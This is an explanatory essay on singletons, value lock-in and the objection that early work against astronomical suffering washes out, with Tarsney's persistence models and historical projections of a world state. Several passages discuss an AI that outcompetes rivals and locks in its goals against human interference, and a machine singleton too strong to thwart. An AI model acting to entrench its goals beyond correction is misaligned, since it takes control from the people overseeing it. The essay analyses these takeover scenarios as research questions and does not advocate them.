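# Singletons and the objection that early work against future suffering washes out

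## The objection that early influence fades, and the reply from a single world power

Some people think the most important thing they can do is prevent enormous suffering thousands or even millions of years from now. Critics answer that nothing anyone does today will still make a predictable difference by then, because later wars, inventions and changes of mind will have swamped its effects. One reply relies on the idea of a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) may give rise to a singleton that holds its values fixed, so work on those values now would keep making a difference for as long as the singleton lasts.

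The dispute is part of a larger argument over longtermism, the view that what people ought to do today depends mainly on how their choices affect the very long-run future. Much longtermist writing concerns human extinction, but the altruists in this dispute worry more about a future that contains a vast amount of misery.

### Suffering risks

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a paper from a research group that works mainly on this subject, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that people can expect and could do something about. An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, defines them more plainly as risks of intense suffering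 vastly greater than all that has existed on Earth. Neither definition depends on whether happiness outweighs the suffering. Althaus and Gloor describe a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event still counts as an s-risk, even though there are ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one.

Their main example is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, whose goals include nothing about suffering. More resources help with almost any goal, so the system expands into space, building worker robots, factories, machinery for settling other planets, and supercomputers that simulate past Earths for scientific purposes. Some of the robots and simulated creatures might be able to feel pain. Because the system has no concern for suffering, it would create such minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. With a galaxy's resources,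 even a small share used this way would add up to an enormous amount of pain. The example assumes that digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

Factory farming, which DiGiovanni discusses in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, is a rough precedent on Earth. It grew out of the same industrial economy that made people richer. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Hardly anyone involved set out to make animals suffer. DiGiovanni calls s-risks that arise as unintended consequences "incidental". He distinguishes them from the deliberate harm that a sadistic or vengeful agent might inflict, and from suffering that no agent causes, such as that of wild animals.

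People who want to prevent future suffering care so much about whether an effect lasts partly because they cannot rely on preventing extinction. Human extinction would be permanent, so preventing it automatically has a lasting effect. But people who hold a suffering-focused ethics, which gives foremost priority to reducing suffering, have less reason to want this. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying more lottery tickets over possible futures, some wonderful and some horrifying. The more weight someone puts on suffering, the worse the lottery looks, and the more sense it makes to work on improving the quality of the future, where changes do not automatically last.

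DiGiovanni responds by looking for persistent states, the longtermist term for conditions of the world that last a very long time once they begin. Small improvements that are supposed to compound over centuries are fragile, since an unforeseen event can stop them or turn them into harm. But if the world will soon settle into one of several persistent states, and one is much more prone to s-risks than another, an altruist only has to foresee which near-term events push the world toward each. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which persistent states are dangerous. His alternative is to leave future people better able to prevent s-risks, for example by spreading norms against gambling with immense suffering, but this faces the same problem because the norms have to survive until they are needed.

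### The washing-out objection

The objection is that the effects of early work against future suffering will "wash out", or fade until they no longer make a predictable difference to the long-run future. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) compares how fast the stakes of an action may grow as one looks further ahead with how fast the ability to predict its effects shrinks. If predictability falls fast enough, near-term consequences should decide what people do.

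The objection rests mostly on history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) reviews the ways in which sovereign states have lost their stability. Foreign powers invade. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies attacked it. Rulers die, and their successors see things differently. Soldiers and officials whom a regime depends on turn against it. New technology changes which ideas can spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. *AGI and Lock-in* uses these cases to argue that the same causes might stop operating in future, but they support the objection equally well, because no state, church or school of thought has yet kept out all these pressures.

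Competition makes the problem worse because it systematically favours values that help their holders win, whatever the founders intended. Agriculture let larger numbers of people live close together, which favoured hierarchical political organisation, so societies that had prized equality probably came to accept hierarchy. Japan gave up guns almost completely while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably out of fear of the well-equipped outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an extreme version of this process, as a rival to their own view, in which intelligent life spreads through the stars and evolves rapidly towards whatever reproduces best. Concern for the suffering of others seems very vulnerable in such a world, because a group that devotes resources to it competes against equals that don't. An altruist who instilled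 compassion in one generation would then have made very little difference by the thousandth.

Some quantitative evidence suggests that the effects of even violent shocks fade. The philosopher David Thorstad draws on it in his criticism of longtermism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, researchers could detect no remaining effect on population size, poverty rates or consumption patterns half a century after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam. Other studies do find long-lasting effects of some events, though Thorstad thinks there are few well-established cases. The bombing studies bear on the objection only indirectly, since they measured how people lived and not what they valued or who governed them. Still, if levelling a city has no measurable effect on its economy fifty years later, claims that a pamphlet or a research grant will have lasting influence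 need strong evidence.

The objection can hold even if effects last. A small act today might change everything about the year 10,000, but if the change is as likely to be bad as good, nobody has a reason to perform the act. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) separates two complaints. The first, which he calls the control challenge, is that people lack the power to make an important and lasting difference, however much they know. The second, the epistemic challenge, is that actions that would improve the far future may exist, but nobody can tell them apart from actions that would worsen it or do nothing. Tarsney's evidence for the second includes the poor record of expert forecasters over even a few years and the sensitivity of complex systems to tiny differences in their starting conditions. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel goes further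 and argues that nobody can be justified in believing that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now, partly because people cannot even guess which actions would make good effects more likely at that distance.

Many people who raise the objection exempt extinction from it, as the philosopher William MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They conclude that we should work on survival and leave the rest to later generations. Althaus and Gloor's lottery shows why suffering-focused altruists cannot accept that conclusion. MacAskill thinks an adequate answer to the objection must identify effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, they last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, and they change the expected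 value of even the very distant future.

### What a singleton is

The reply is that most of the pressures in the historical list come from rivals, so a world without rivals might behave differently. Japan's policy on guns, for example, held while no strong rival was near and ended when one appeared. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes a world without rivals, called a singleton, in which "there is a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The present world is instead multipolar, meaning that several independent powers compete and none can overrule the rest.

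A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to threaten or thwart. Bostrom also describes a singleton without a government, based on a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people accept the code, and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and eventually everyone does. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the code and its adherents together form a singleton. Something similar could happen if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values.

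A world government is therefore only one kind of singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton need not be monolithic, since it might contain a great variety of independent people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might be nearly invisible in daily life while it enforces a few background conditions. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race that no participant can safely leave on its own.

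The concept is narrower in another respect. A government that ruled all of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach, or an alien civilisation close enough to interfere, because there would be more than one top-level power and competition between them could start again. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect each other. So for the reply to work over millions of years, a singleton would have to form before its domain broke up into independent settlements, or else keep control of the settlements as they spread.

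Bostrom thinks Earth-originating life will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown larger over history. He warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

### Value lock-in

The definition of a singleton does not require its values to stay the same. A world republic remains a singleton even if its voters change their minds every century. The reply therefore also needs the concept of value lock-in, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define by comparing the situation before and after some point in time. Before that point, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of the original possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The authors also count lock-ins that end, if they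 last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is.

Forethought defines lock-in by what powerful actors will probably do. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described it as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids this wording because it depends on which options actors have, and that is hard to determine for beings designed to dislike certain changes. A ruler who could abandon a doctrine but almost certainly never will has locked it in under Forethought's definition, though arguably not under Ord's. Forethought acknowledges that its definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

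Value lock-in doesn't require a singleton, since the definition covers all powerful actors, and there may be several. MacAskill describes a world in which holding territory is so much easier than taking it that rival powers keep their shares, and perhaps their values, indefinitely. This multipolar lock-in would also answer the washing-out objection. The singleton may feature so prominently in the argument because it is the case where it's easiest to see how pressure from rivals could end.

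Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's central case is close to a singleton. They describe a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time, and whose goals include keeping that power. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it technically feasible for such an institution to pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution.

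### The reply in four premises

Gloor gave an early suffering-focused version of the reply in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals, which makes those goals an attractive thing to influence. DiGiovanni considers the most important moment to be the arrival of the first AI that can both outcompete other AIs and lock in its goals against human interference. Not all altruists who share Gloor's aims accept his conclusion. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding asked what work would best reduce suffering and responded to Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph.

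Laid out in full, the reply has four premises:

1. **Formation.** A singleton comes into existence.
2. **Stability.** The singleton keeps its values for a very long time.
3. **Influence.** What people do early on can predictably affect those values.
4. **Improvement.** The effect is less suffering than there would otherwise have been.

Formation and stability concern whether anything settled early can last. Influence and improvement concern whether altruists can affect what lasts, and whether they would change it for the better. An argument for formation and stability does not establish influence or improvement. For example, proof that a singleton could hold its values for a trillion years would not show how to affect those values.

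The conclusion needs all four conditions. If no singleton forms, and no other arrangement shuts competition down, the pressures that have undone earlier founders continue. If one forms but its values drift, whatever its founders learned from altruists is lost, as the founding ideals of most states have been. Altruists might also fail to influence the singleton at all. A movement could spend thirty years spreading concern for all sentient beings, only for the singleton to grow out of a military project whose staff never came across it. It is harder to notice when influence fails to reduce suffering. The movement might put kinder people in charge, and they might be kind to humans but give no thought to animals or digital minds. Early action would then have permanently changed the singleton's values, but total suffering could have risen or fallen.

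The premise that early work would improve the outcome differs from the others because the work could instead increase suffering. The other premises concern how likely a singleton is to form and remain stable, and how much early work could influence it. If early work did increase suffering, a stable singleton would make the harm last as long as the benefit would have.

Tarsney discusses "persistent-difference strategies", in which someone tries to bring about a better state of the world and counts on it to last. Their value depends on four factors: how much better the state is, how far action can raise its probability, how long it lasts, and how long the worse state would last if the attempt failed. The reply's premises cover the first three fairly directly. The fourth, which Tarsney calls complement persistence, is easy to overlook. If a singleton with bad values would soon reform itself,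 then giving it good values gains only the interval before the reform. For early work to matter over millions of years, the singleton must hold its values firmly whether the altruists succeed or fail.

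## Mathematical models of how long early influence lasts

Tarsney built a model to calculate whether growing stakes outweigh fading influence. A singleton would mainly change one of its terms.

### Nullifying events

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and yields, on his estimate, 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. The other pays for work to prevent human extinction, such as research on dangerous pathogens. A donor who chooses the second hopes to put the world into a better state, called S, within 1,000 years, and counts on it staying there. In this example, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation somewhere within reach of Earth.

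The benefit ends with what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which the state of the world no longer depends on the donation. A negative event takes the world out of S regardless of earlier actions, as when a plague kills the civilisation that the donor helped to save. A positive event puts the world into S anyway, as when another intelligent species evolves after humans have died out. The events arrive at a constant average rate of r per year, so the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). If r is 1 in 1,000, the donor's influence has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

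Tarsney meant the model to cover any attempt to make a lasting difference, including changes in moral values. For someone worried about astronomical suffering, S might be a state in which the most powerful actors try to prevent suffering. A negative event would then be a conquest or a change of doctrine, and a positive event would be a later reform that succeeded without help from the earlier movement.

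With n(t) for the number of stars that settlers have reached by year t, the expected value of the grant is:

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n(t)] · e^(−rt) dt

Time t is measured from the 1,000-year mark, and p is how much the grant raises the probability that the world is in S at that moment. Each year, S is better for Earth than its absence by vₑ, and better for each settled star by vₛ. T is the time after which nothing can live. The bracket grows while e^(−rt) shrinks. For any constant r above zero, the decay eventually outweighs the growth, because exponential decay outpaces growth with the cube of time, but if r is small enough this may take billions of years.

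Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could change its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours available, so he assumes it has two trillionths of that effect. He considers this value far too pessimistic and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

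He then runs two versions. In the cubic growth model, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million of them on average. In the steady state model, they never leave the solar system, and Earth keeps producing value at its present level for up to 500 million years. The table gives his results as multiples of the public health benchmark.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Cubic growth model | Time by which 99% of the cubic value has arrived | Steady state model |
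|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 1 million years | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 5.6 million years | 0.01 |

A tenfold drop in r makes the grant about ten times as valuable without space settlement, but can make it 10,000 times as valuable with settlement, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. The last step in the table is smaller because the settlers have by then left the Milky Way for emptier space. The extinction grant beats public health if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year in the cubic model, and below about 1 in 83 million in the steady state model.

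Both thresholds depend heavily on guesses. If $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion and the solar system comes to hold a hundred times as much value as it does now, the steady state threshold rises to 0.006 a year, or about 1 in 170. Changing those two inputs makes it 500,000 times higher. Tarsney doesn't estimate r, but he thinks it is below 1 in 100 a year and sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. One component of r, the rate at which alien civilisations arise, has plausible estimates that span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

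His conclusion therefore depends more on uncertainty about r than on any particular value of r. He argues that a reasonable person should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to eventual space settlement, and then at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to r being 1 in a million or lower. Together these give a 1 in a million chance of gaining 47 million units, so the extinction grant is worth at least 47 times the public health grant in expectation. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge for people who maximise expected value, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions. He thinks the question is still open for people who distrust decisions based on minuscule chances of enormous payoffs.

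The result applies poorly to work on values. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for efforts to reform institutions or change moral attitudes than for efforts to prevent extinction, because later people can undo such reforms or achieve them without help. Most altruists who focus on future suffering work on values or institutions. They need a reason to think that r could be as low for a value as for the survival of a species, and the possibility of a singleton is their main candidate.

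The model also leaves out the period that may be hardest for early efforts to survive. In a 2022 critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that an intervention must persist for 1,000 years before the model begins to erode it. The parameter p does cover those years, since it measures the change in probability at the end of them. But Tarsney derives p from a share of total working hours, and that calculation doesn't account for early gains that are lost in, say, year 200. This omission matters a great deal for a moral movement. If its ideas lose their hold at a rate of 1% a year, their chance of lasting the first 1,000 years is only 1 in 22,000.

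### Erosion by growth

Values can also fade without a sudden nullifying event, such as a war or revolution, if the people who hold them gain resources more slowly than others. Suppose that two groups start with equal resources, one committed to preventing suffering and the other indifferent to it, and that the indifferent group's resources grow 1% a year faster. The ratio of their resources grows by a factor of about 2.7 every century. After 1,000 years it is 22,000 to 1, and the compassionate group holds 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.0045%, of the total. If the gap is only 0.1% a year, the compassionate group still holds 27% after 1,000 years and falls to 0.0045% after 10,000.

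Once the compassionate group is small, its share shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, just as expected influence does under a constant rate of nullifying events. A growth gap therefore has the same effect as raising r. With Tarsney's cautious inputs for the cubic model, a gap of 0.02% a year would put an intervention below break-even, even without any nullifying events.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the result of such a process an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He too cites the spread of farming, which prevailed although early farmers ate worse and were sicker than hunter-gatherers. He describes two ways competition could settle the long-run future. Technology might stop advancing, so that whichever practices are most competitive at that point stay dominant. Or competition might change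 what people want, so that a later generation that gained the power to choose its future would base its choice on those changed values.

A constant gap over 1,000 years is a strong assumption, though. Assadi notes that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to favour the institutions best suited to any one level of technology, so a practice that helps in one century may be a handicap in the next. He expects selection to catch up if technology slows down. Physical limits also constrain growth. In Tarsney's cubic model, total resources grow by about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years of settlement and by 0.01% a year after 30,000. Past that point, a group can keep growing 1% faster than its neighbours only by taking their resources, which it couldn't do in a defence-dominant world.

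The compassionate group might also close the gap by putting all its resources into growth now and acting on its values later. This could work if compassion barely slows its growth until then. But the group would have to keep its values while living and choosing exactly as its indifferent rivals do, possibly for thousands of years.

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competitive erosion: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He suggests estimating the probability that each is absent, given that the ones before it are absent, and multiplying the three probabilities. If each is one half, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%, provided nothing else could prevent it. Only a world government is plainly a singleton, although very strong coordination could amount to one on Bostrom's definition.

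### Races between colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) analysed what happens when none of these conditions holds and competitors are spreading through space. In his model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases such as stars. A small colonising craft, called a seed, lands at an oasis and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while, then uses its resources to launch more seeds, some of which are lost on the way. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because nobody enforces property rights there.

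The main result is that, in Hanson's equilibrium, on average one of the seeds launched by each colony at the front of the expansion survives to found another colony. All the growth at the oases goes into covering losses in flight. Suppose instead that each frontier colony could found two new colonies and still keep pace with the others. One of them could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, still found slightly more than one new colony, and get ahead. Its descendants would become the front, and the same reasoning would apply to them until no colony at the front had anything to spare.

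A frontier colony that devoted resources to preventing suffering would launch later or launch fewer seeds, and others would overtake it, however sincerely its founders held their ideals. Two civilisations with opposite moral outlooks would therefore end up behaving the same way at the front, and early work on either one's values would have washed out there. Selection would not remove values that don't slow expansion, but concern for suffering could be one of these only if cruelty never saved anyone time or material.

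Hanson's result requires that colonists differ in their values or be able to change, that colonies be free to act on their own, and that the process run long enough for selection to dominate. He acknowledges that these are not the only reasonable assumptions. In later work, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era, and a singleton would supply such coordination. It would probably have to act before the first launches because, as Hanson notes, property rights seem especially hard to enforce against craft travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

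The number of generations also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so selection has many generations to act on. If a civilisation instead sends craft directly over very long distances, there are few generations, and competitive pressure might lead to other strategies. Hanson's model is best read as describing where a race ends if it goes on long enough, and it gives no date by which the founders' values would be gone.

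### What a singleton does to the average

In Tarsney's terms, a singleton might have a far lower r than a world of competing powers, especially if advanced AI also removed many of the internal causes of change. The effect on expected influence is easiest to see with made-up numbers, which are not estimates.

Suppose that without a singleton, some early influence has a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, so it lasts 1,000 years on average. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a singleton that takes on the influence and has a hazard rate of 1 in 10 million a year. The influence would then last 10 million years on average, so this case adds 500,000 years to the expected duration. The other 95% adds 950. The singleton case therefore accounts for more than 99.8% of the expected duration, and an altruist who cares about expected duration should think almost entirely about it.

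The average doesn't show how often the influence fails. In this example, there is an even chance that it ends within about 750 years. But if it has lasted 10,000 years, a singleton is almost certainly preserving it, because hardly any influence survives that long without one. Tarsney similarly argues that anyone uncertain about r should expect the remaining danger to fall as time passes without a nullifying event, since survival is evidence that the rate is low. The effective discount on the far future then approaches the one implied by the lowest possible rate.

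Changing the inputs can remove the singleton's dominance. If its hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, its branch adds 500 years, less than the 950 from the other branch. The example also assumes that early work is as likely to shape a singleton's values as those of ordinary institutions. If it is about 500 times less likely to shape a singleton's, the two branches are worth about the same. This is plausible for a moral movement with some influence among voters but none in the laboratory or ministry where the singleton begins.

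The influence that lasts for these expected years could be for better or worse. If an altruist has a 51% chance of improving the singleton's values and a 49% chance of worsening them by the same amount, the expected net gain is equivalent to improved values for only 2% of the 500,000 years.

### Does a stable state eventually arrive?

Critics can argue from history that a 5% chance of a stable singleton is too high, since no arrangement has lasted so far. MacAskill answers in his Forethought essay that past turmoil is weak evidence of how things end. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it still comes to rest in one slot.

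Suppose that the world can enter some state that it never leaves, and that each century it has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that it is still outside that state is about 37% after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years. Any constant chance, however small, makes entry almost certain eventually. The world can stay outside forever only if the chance keeps falling fast enough. So a society with a history of repeated upheaval may still end up in a permanent state.

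The argument is a weaker defence of early influence than it looks, partly because extinction and a lasting balance of power among several countries are also final states. The steady chance applies to all final states together, and the world stays in whichever comes first. A singleton is therefore certain only if no other final state is possible.

The delay is a bigger problem, because early influence may be lost before the stable state begins. If influence has a constant hazard rate of r a year and the world enters the stable state at a constant rate of q a year, the chance that the influence survives until then is q/(q + r). With q at the 1% per century used above and r at 1 in 1,000 a year, that chance is about 9%. If the stable state instead takes 50 years to arrive on average, it is about 95%. A proof that the world will eventually settle down is therefore of little use to people working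 today unless it settles down soon, which is why so much of the reply depends on the timing of AI.

Early influence could also be lost if singletons are only nearly permanent. If a singleton had a 1 in 10,000 chance of forming in any year without one, and a 1 in 10 million chance of ending in any year once formed, the world would spend 99.9% of its time under one singleton or another. But the second singleton need not share anything with the first, so whatever the altruists achieved would end with the first one.

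### Lock-in escape velocity

All these calculations treat the singleton's hazard rate as fixed from the start. MacAskill suggests that it might fall because rulers work to lower it. He imagines a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only 10 years. They spend those years making it very likely that they will hold on for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who reach it can start without knowing how to stay in power for a million years, as long as each period leaves them safer than the one before.

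MacAskill attaches no failure odds to the idea. As an illustration, if the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and the risk halves each period after that, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, about 81% of such regimes never fall (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …). More than half of the 19% that fail do so in the first period. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, 35% of regimes are left after ten periods and fewer than 1% after 44, and none lasts for ever.

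The two cases differ in whether the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 percentage points. Risks that fall more slowly, such as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, add up without limit, so every regime eventually fails.

The length of the periods matters too. If each lasts ten years, a constant 10% risk leaves fewer than 1% of regimes after 440 years. But if each period is twice as long as the last, as MacAskill assumes, the same 10% leaves about 17% after a million years, because the risk per year halves with each period. Some regimes could therefore last longer than our species has existed, even if none lasts for ever. A million years is long enough to answer the washing-out objection, so the mathematical limit matters less than it seems.

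If a ruler needs only a short first foothold, outsiders may also lose the ability to change the outcome well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have had this kind of influence. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years, and might last far longer if the country wins a race to superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions built on those values.

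The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the risk keeps halving. A single later period in which the risk jumps back to 50%, perhaps because of an alien civilisation or an unforeseen flaw in the regime's institutions, would cut the 81% to about 41%. The model also covers only the regime's survival, not the survival of its values. A government could stay in power for ever but change its views on animals in its second century, so the people who shaped its original views would have influenced its policy for at most 200 years.

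### Small probabilities of vast value

The remaining objection is that none of this should persuade a sensible person, because the totals depend on unlikely events with huge payoffs. Friedman and colleagues compare Tarsney's reasoning to accepting "Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, an unarmed stranger promises an absurdly large reward to anyone who hands over their wallet, and a person who strictly maximises expected value must comply if the promised reward is large enough. Philosophers call a willingness to reason this way fanaticism.

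Tarsney measures how much a decision depends on improbable outcomes by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, a little more at a time, until the preferred option changes. With the most cautious inputs, the longtermist grant's advantage might depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, so ignoring a tiny share of the possibilities would reverse the choice. Someone who thinks that $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, and that space settlement and great stability are each more likely than not, might have to ignore outcomes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more to reverse it. Tarsney finds both positions reasonable.

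The singleton reply involves two separate probabilities. The chance that a stable singleton forms may not be small, and if it is several per cent, relying on it is no more fanatical than buying house insurance. The chance that one person's donation or career alters the singleton's values is likely to be tiny, however likely a singleton is. But many ordinary decisions also involve a tiny chance of making a difference. A voter in a national election is very unlikely to change the result, yet few people think it fanatical to vote for the sake of the result.

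Early work on a singleton's values is harder to defend than a vote, which voters can usually justify by saying which candidate they prefer and why. It is harder because p is the chance of a good outcome with the work minus the chance without it. When that difference is 1 in 50 trillion, even a slight misjudgement of either probability could mean that p is really negative. Tarsney notes that p can be negative, and an imaginary sceptic in Friedman and colleagues' paper suggests that the money might make things worse.

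Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty has a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues accuse him of making an unjustified assumption about the expected value of space settlement that biases his results upwards. When his argument uses the most optimistic scenario, in which each star powers simulated minds equivalent to 10²⁵ happy human lives, he has to assume that the average value of a settled star in all other scenarios is at least zero. People who worry about astronomical suffering doubt that assumption. For them, a low r and a large n(t) increase the size of the possible effect but don't determine whether it is good or bad. They would have to defend their own estimate of vₛ, the amount by which their work makes each settled star better or worse, before the size of the integral could support their case.

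## The historical record of political unification and lasting rule

Replacing made-up hazard rates with real ones requires historical evidence. No singleton has ever existed, so this evidence is indirect. It consists of a long trend towards larger states and the lifespans of past governments and doctrines.

### Larger states and fewer of them

Bostrom bases part of his case for an eventual singleton on the progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organisations and regional alliances. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about half a million independent political units existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and counted 193 in his own day. On those figures, the number has halved about every 310 years on average. At that rate, only one state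 would remain by about AD 4350.

Carneiro attributes the trend mainly to war between groups that could not move away. Villages in the Amazon forest fought each other, but farmland was plentiful, so the losers moved and founded another village. On the coast of Peru, farming villages lay in short river valleys with desert on either side. The losers had to stay and submit, and the winners built chiefdoms and later kingdoms. The theory fits a crowded planet, since no country today can move elsewhere. But if people settle space, defeated groups may be able to leave again, which would ease the pressure towards unification.

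In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) fitted curves to the area of the world's largest state over 5,000 years. They found that it grew exponentially on average, in three phases that reflect how fast messages could travel. The most populous state's share of humanity also grew exponentially. In another chapter of the same book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, they found that the "effective number" of states has fallen exponentially. This measure, which political scientists normally apply to parties, equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If one state held half the world's land and two others a quarter each, the effective number would be 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7. Because the shares are squared, tiny states hardly affect the result.

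The counts behind such work are rough. The book's opening chapter, *More People and Yet Fewer States*, estimates that there were tens of thousands of tribes and states 5,000 years ago, far fewer than the half million Carneiro estimated for a later date.

In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) fitted a quadratic curve to 12,000 years of data on political integration and extended it into the future. The data covered all 289 cases in a standard catalogue of archaeological traditions. Their subtitle, "An Exercise in Archaeomancy", jokingly compares the method to divination, and they concede that the analysis may have methodological and theoretical problems.

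### The argument that a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt proposes a reason why the trend should end in a single state, which a fitted curve does not provide. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and argues that competition between states leads to it. States cannot count on others for protection, so each arms itself, and its neighbours must arm in response. A technical lead may win a war, so weapons become steadily more destructive, until no state can protect its own people. Wendt borrows the political theorist Daniel Deudney's comparison of states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states today to eggs.

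Fear of war is not enough to unite states, because nuclear powers can deter each other and stay separate. Wendt therefore adds a psychological cause, the struggle for recognition, in which people and groups fight to have others treat them as equals with rights of their own. A power that denies others equal standing has to keep spending resources to hold them down, and it gains little from the respect of people it considers inferior. Wendt thinks equal recognition stays insecure as long as any state can withdraw it by going to war, so only a world state that enforces it can be stable.

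Wendt concedes that nobody can settle the question from "inside history", before the process has finished. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that Wendt leaves too little room for human choice, which could bring about or prevent a world state. Even if Wendt is right, his world state might not be able to hold values fixed, because it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members and even let them keep national armies. Wendt's mechanism also works only for those who can struggle for recognition, so it gives no reason to expect concern for animals.

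Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, reviewed the main schools of international relations theory and found scholars in each who expect some form of global governance. They argue that it will come within centuries, citing the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. Their category is broader than a singleton because it includes unions of states so intertwined that war between them is virtually impossible.

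| Source | Evidence | Projected world state |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Size of the largest state over 5,000 years | About 4400 by area, 5300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states over 5,000 years | About 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration over 12,000 years | By 5000 |
| Carneiro | Number of political units since 1500 BC | Hundreds of years from 2005, maybe thousands |
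| Wendt | Theory of arms competition and recognition | A guess of 100 to 200 years from 2003 |
| Jebari and Adler | Theories of international relations, and 50 years of growth in trade and institutions | Within a few centuries |

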